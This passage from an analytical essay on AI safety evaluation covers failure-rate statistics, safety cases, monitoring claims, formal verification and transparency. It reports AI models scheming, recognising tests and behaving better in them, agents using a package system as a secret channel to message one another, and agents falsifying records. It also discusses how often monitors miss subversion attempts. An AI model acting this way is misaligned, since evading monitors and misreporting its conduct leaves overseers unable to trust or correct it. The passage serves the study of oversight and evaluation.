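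### The rule of three

A different calculation applies when the auditor wants to know how often a system fails. If it fails in a share *f* of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the statistical rule of three, an auditor who sees 3,000 runs without a failure can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. A company whose agents perform a million tasks a day could still have up to 1,000 failures daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million runs without a failure, and the company should still expect one failure a day at that rate.

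The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. The 1,200 agents on the message board in July 2026 influenced one another, so they were not 1,200 separate trials. Tests can also be too short or too simple. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted. When OpenAI's staff began using it, they saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and the company paused access to build new tests.

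### When the model recognises the test

Both calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. OpenAI and Apollo Research found a problem with this assumption when they tried to train models not to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), after they taught two models to read and reason about anti-scheming rules before acting, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

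However, the models often noted in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced scheming, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. Part of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests. OpenAI acknowledges this and adds that rare but serious failures remained.

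Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Then only 300,000 of three million clean runs provide any information about real use, so the bound on the model's failure rate in use rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, the auditor learns nothing about that rate, no matter how many tests she runs.

The same thing happens to the audit for hidden objectives. If models with a hidden objective recognise nine audits in ten and conceal the objective perfectly in those, the detection rate falls from 58% to 5.8%. A clean audit then lowers the chance that a model has a hidden objective only from 10% to 9.5%.

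An auditor could correct for this if she knew how often the model recognises a test, but a model can recognise one without writing that down. She can make the tests more realistic or check the model's activations for signs that it recognises them, but neither method shows whether she has caught every case.

### Safety cases

No single test can establish safety, so a developer has to combine several kinds of evidence, and outsiders need to see how it does so. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually do not explain why their test results indicate safety. A safety case is meant to provide that explanation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a report containing a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety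 cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, similarly describe an argument that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context, which is a weaker claim than saying nothing will go wrong.

For the agent that migrates customer data, the main claim might be that it will not destroy the only copy of anything. One supporting claim could be that the agent's account has no permission to delete backups, and another that the agent cannot obtain that permission. An engineer can check the first supporting claim in the account's settings, but the second is harder to check because she has to think of every way the agent might get the permission.

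*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer might argue that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. The developer could argue that the model is incapable of scheming, that it could not do serious harm that way, or that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it tried. Anthropic thinks inability is probably the cleanest argument for models that are not yet dangerous, but finds it unclear how to rule out some threats once models are good strategists. The inability argument is already much harder to use now that agents can break into another company's servers.

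Explanations can help a safety case show that a model's behavior in tests will carry over to real use. Suppose a model refuses to delete backups in a test. If it refused because there was no other copy, an auditor can expect it to refuse in real use too, but not if it refused because the scenario looked like a test. She can only rely on the explanation if it is faithful to the model's actual reason, so anything that makes explanations unreliable also weakens the safety case.

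A safety case also gives outsiders an argument to challenge. Brundage (2026) observes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes one such challenge. The reviewers read the case separately and noted their concerns, then checked whether its conclusions followed from its premises. They built a model of the system, worked through four ways it might cause harm, searched for counterclaims and assessed how strongly the evidence supported the conclusions. Reviewers can do much of this without running the AI system, but they still have to trust that the developer reported its results honestly.

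### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

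The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, isolate them during training and monitor them live, with a system that can pause a run automatically. They should store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. They should also track how often models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which work must stop.

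The limits on test recognition are the most relevant to coverage, because they would make a developer stop when its evidence became too weak. But they depend on a good measure of that recognition. If the developer counts only the times a model writes that it suspects a test, a model that stops writing this will appear to have improved.

These guidelines cover training but not use, inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own work, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It does not yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. By December, OpenAI wanted developers to prove they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, the proof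 would focus on monitorability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce it.

### The four claims Apollo Research is to assess

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion that a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue. Subversion here means a model's attempts to undermine the measures that align or control it or its successors. Apollo has since agreed to assess versions of these claims at OpenAI, with less access than an employee would have.

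| Claim | What would refute it | How a clean result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training runs that earned more reward through subversion | The model may have learned it from rewards for something else |
| Strong tests suggest no tendency towards subversion | Attempts at subversion in the tests | The model may have recognised the tests |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | One attempt in the company's records | Monitors may have missed it |
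| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | A known example that the monitors miss | Real attempts may look different, or involve no written reasoning |

To check the claim about training, Apollo Research would need the training transcripts and the rewards they earned. Ideally, it would also retrain a copy of the model without a suspect reward and see whether the tendency disappeared. Searching for rewarded subversion is not enough, because subversion can develop without being rewarded directly. OpenAI believes its agents' secret message board grew out of training to collaborate through an official tool. Apollo has also found that the reinforcement learning used for real products makes models more inclined to seek rewards.

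The claim about tests needs evidence that the tests were strong. Apollo could plant a tendency towards subversion in a copy of the model and check whether the tests reveal it, though a planted tendency may be easier to find than a natural one. Apollo would also have to estimate how often the model distinguished the tests from real use.

The claim about internal use is unusual because it concerns the past. The number of runs is finite, so an auditor with complete logs could in principle have a monitor read all of them. Her conclusion would then depend on how reliable the monitor is. At the rates from AISI's test, it would miss a single attempt 19% of the time if it saw only actions, and 51% of the time if it also saw the reasoning. The chance of missing three independent attempts would be 0.19³, or 0.7%, in the first case and 0.51³, or 13%, in the second. UA.News reports that the assessment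 will cover only agreed models and periods, so a clean result could not support a claim of "never" outside them.

To test the claim about detection, Apollo could insert known examples of subversion into ordinary transcripts and count how many the monitors flag. Some of these examples should contain no incriminating text, because some of Astra's successful simulated attacks had no written reasoning.

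OpenAI's version of the claims, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it, is weaker than Apollo's. Apollo's list requires that subversive reasoning "would be detected", while OpenAI's requires only that it "would be detectable". Reasoning can be detectable in a transcript that no monitor ever reads. OpenAI's version of the second claim is that strong tests "do not elicit subversion", which describes the test results and leaves the reader to infer the model's tendencies.

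Neither list includes a claim that somebody would act on an alert. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in June and let the run continue, so a safety case based on these four claims would not have covered the company's failure to act.

### What mathematical proof can establish

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range, even when there are infinitely many, instead of testing a sample. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2*x* − *y*), where *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its smallest possible output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and its largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the network accepts every applicant whose output exceeds 0.4, it accepts everyone in the range.

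A verifier can pass such ranges from layer to layer, but they become too wide to be useful. If a later neuron subtracts two identical outputs, the result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −0.6 to 0.6. More exact methods track whether each neuron is on or off. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so the software has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

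In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used an exact method on small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 such neurons. They proved, for example, that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found inputs that violated some of the properties they had hoped to prove.

For image classifiers, the usual result is that no change to a given image smaller than a set limit will alter the classifier's answer. Researchers have obtained versions of this guarantee for much larger networks, though sometimes the guarantee is statistical rather than strict. But it doesn't show that the answer is correct. The horse classifier could have passed such a test while relying on the source tag.

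Language models are hard to verify both because they are larger and because a prover needs a formula for the property, which nobody has for "does not deceive the user" or "does not help build a weapon". It is often more practical to prove properties of the ordinary software around the model. For example, if the operating system provably rejects every command to delete files outside one folder, those files are safe from such commands regardless of why the model issues them.

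### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to an AI system's effects on the world. The approach requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to have to provide such guarantees for systems above some level of risk or capability.

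The usual objection is that the world model and the specification are harder to get right than the proof. Suppose OpenAI had wanted to prove before July 2026 that its agents could not communicate with one another. A world model might have listed every network connection between them but treated the system that supplied software packages as a harmless store of files. The proof would have been valid, but the agents would still have used the package system to leave one another messages. A specification can also be ambiguous. For example, "Do not destroy the only copy of anything" leaves unclear whether a summary of a database counts as a copy.

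Supporters can reply that every safety argument makes assumptions about the world, and that a written world model at least lets people criticize those assumptions. An engineer who read that the package system only stored files might have asked whether agents could write to it. The approach also looks much more feasible for a system with few possible actions, such as the controller of a chemical plant, than for an agent with a command line and internet access. I find the objection decisive for general-purpose agents at present, but not for narrower systems.

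Under this programme, people would need to be able to read the specification, the world model and the proof, but the network itself could remain unreadable.

### Whether safety requires transparency at all

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine routinely certifies treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Trials showed that these drugs worked, whereas plausible theories about how the body works have often misled doctors. London therefore thought that an accurate but opaque system could be better than a less accurate one that people can explain, provided that regulators restrict the opaque system to tasks for which trials have shown it to be reliable.

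The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people want interpretability mostly for the sake of other goals, which they can often reach in other ways. The bank's scorecard supports her argument, since an auditor can compare refusal rates for men and women without knowing why any one applicant was refused.

This view is strong for a system that reads scans, because a hospital can try it on patients like those it will treat, count the mistakes and compare them with a radiologist's. It is weaker for the pneumonia models, whose misleading asthma pattern improved their accuracy on past records. A trial in which hospitals acted on the predictions would have exposed the problem, but only by sending some asthma patients home. Doctors found the danger by reading the asthma rule, before it could hurt anyone.

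AI agents pose a further difficulty because, unlike aspirin, they may behave differently when they are being tested. Some Volkswagen diesel cars did this. In 2015, US regulators revealed that the company had programmed them to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving, without seeing the software.

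London and Krishnan could fairly claim this as a success for testing without transparency. The equivalent for agents is to count failures in real use, where the agent has no test to recognise. That could work well for an agent whose mistakes are frequent, visible and easy to undo. It could miss a model with a hidden objective, because the cars polluted on every trip, whereas such a model might do nothing unusual for months and then act when it gets the chance. Agents can also falsify some of the records an auditor would use to count their failures, as happened in about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts.

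How far this approach can go depends on how much harm a failure could do. A regulator can approve a drug before its rare side effects are known because they harm patients one at a time and doctors can stop prescribing it. But she cannot approve an agent that could shut down a power grid and plan to learn from its first failure. She would need either limits on the agent's actions that she can verify without trusting the model, or much better evidence from inside the model than current tools provide.
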